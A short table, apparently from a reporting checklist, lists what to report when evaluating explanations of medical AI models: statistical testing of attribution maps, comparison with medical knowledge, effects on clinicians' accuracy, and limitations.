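| Testing attribution maps for statistical significance | The null hypothesis, the number of independent patients, the correction for multiple tests, and the effect size with its interval |
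| Comparing the explanation with medical knowledge | The reference chosen in advance, and the score of a control that ignores the model or the patient |
| Effect on clinicians | Accuracy with the AI's answer alone and with the explanation added, separately for right and wrong answers |
| Limits | Failed or skipped checks, known misleading cases, and uses that the evidence doesn't support |
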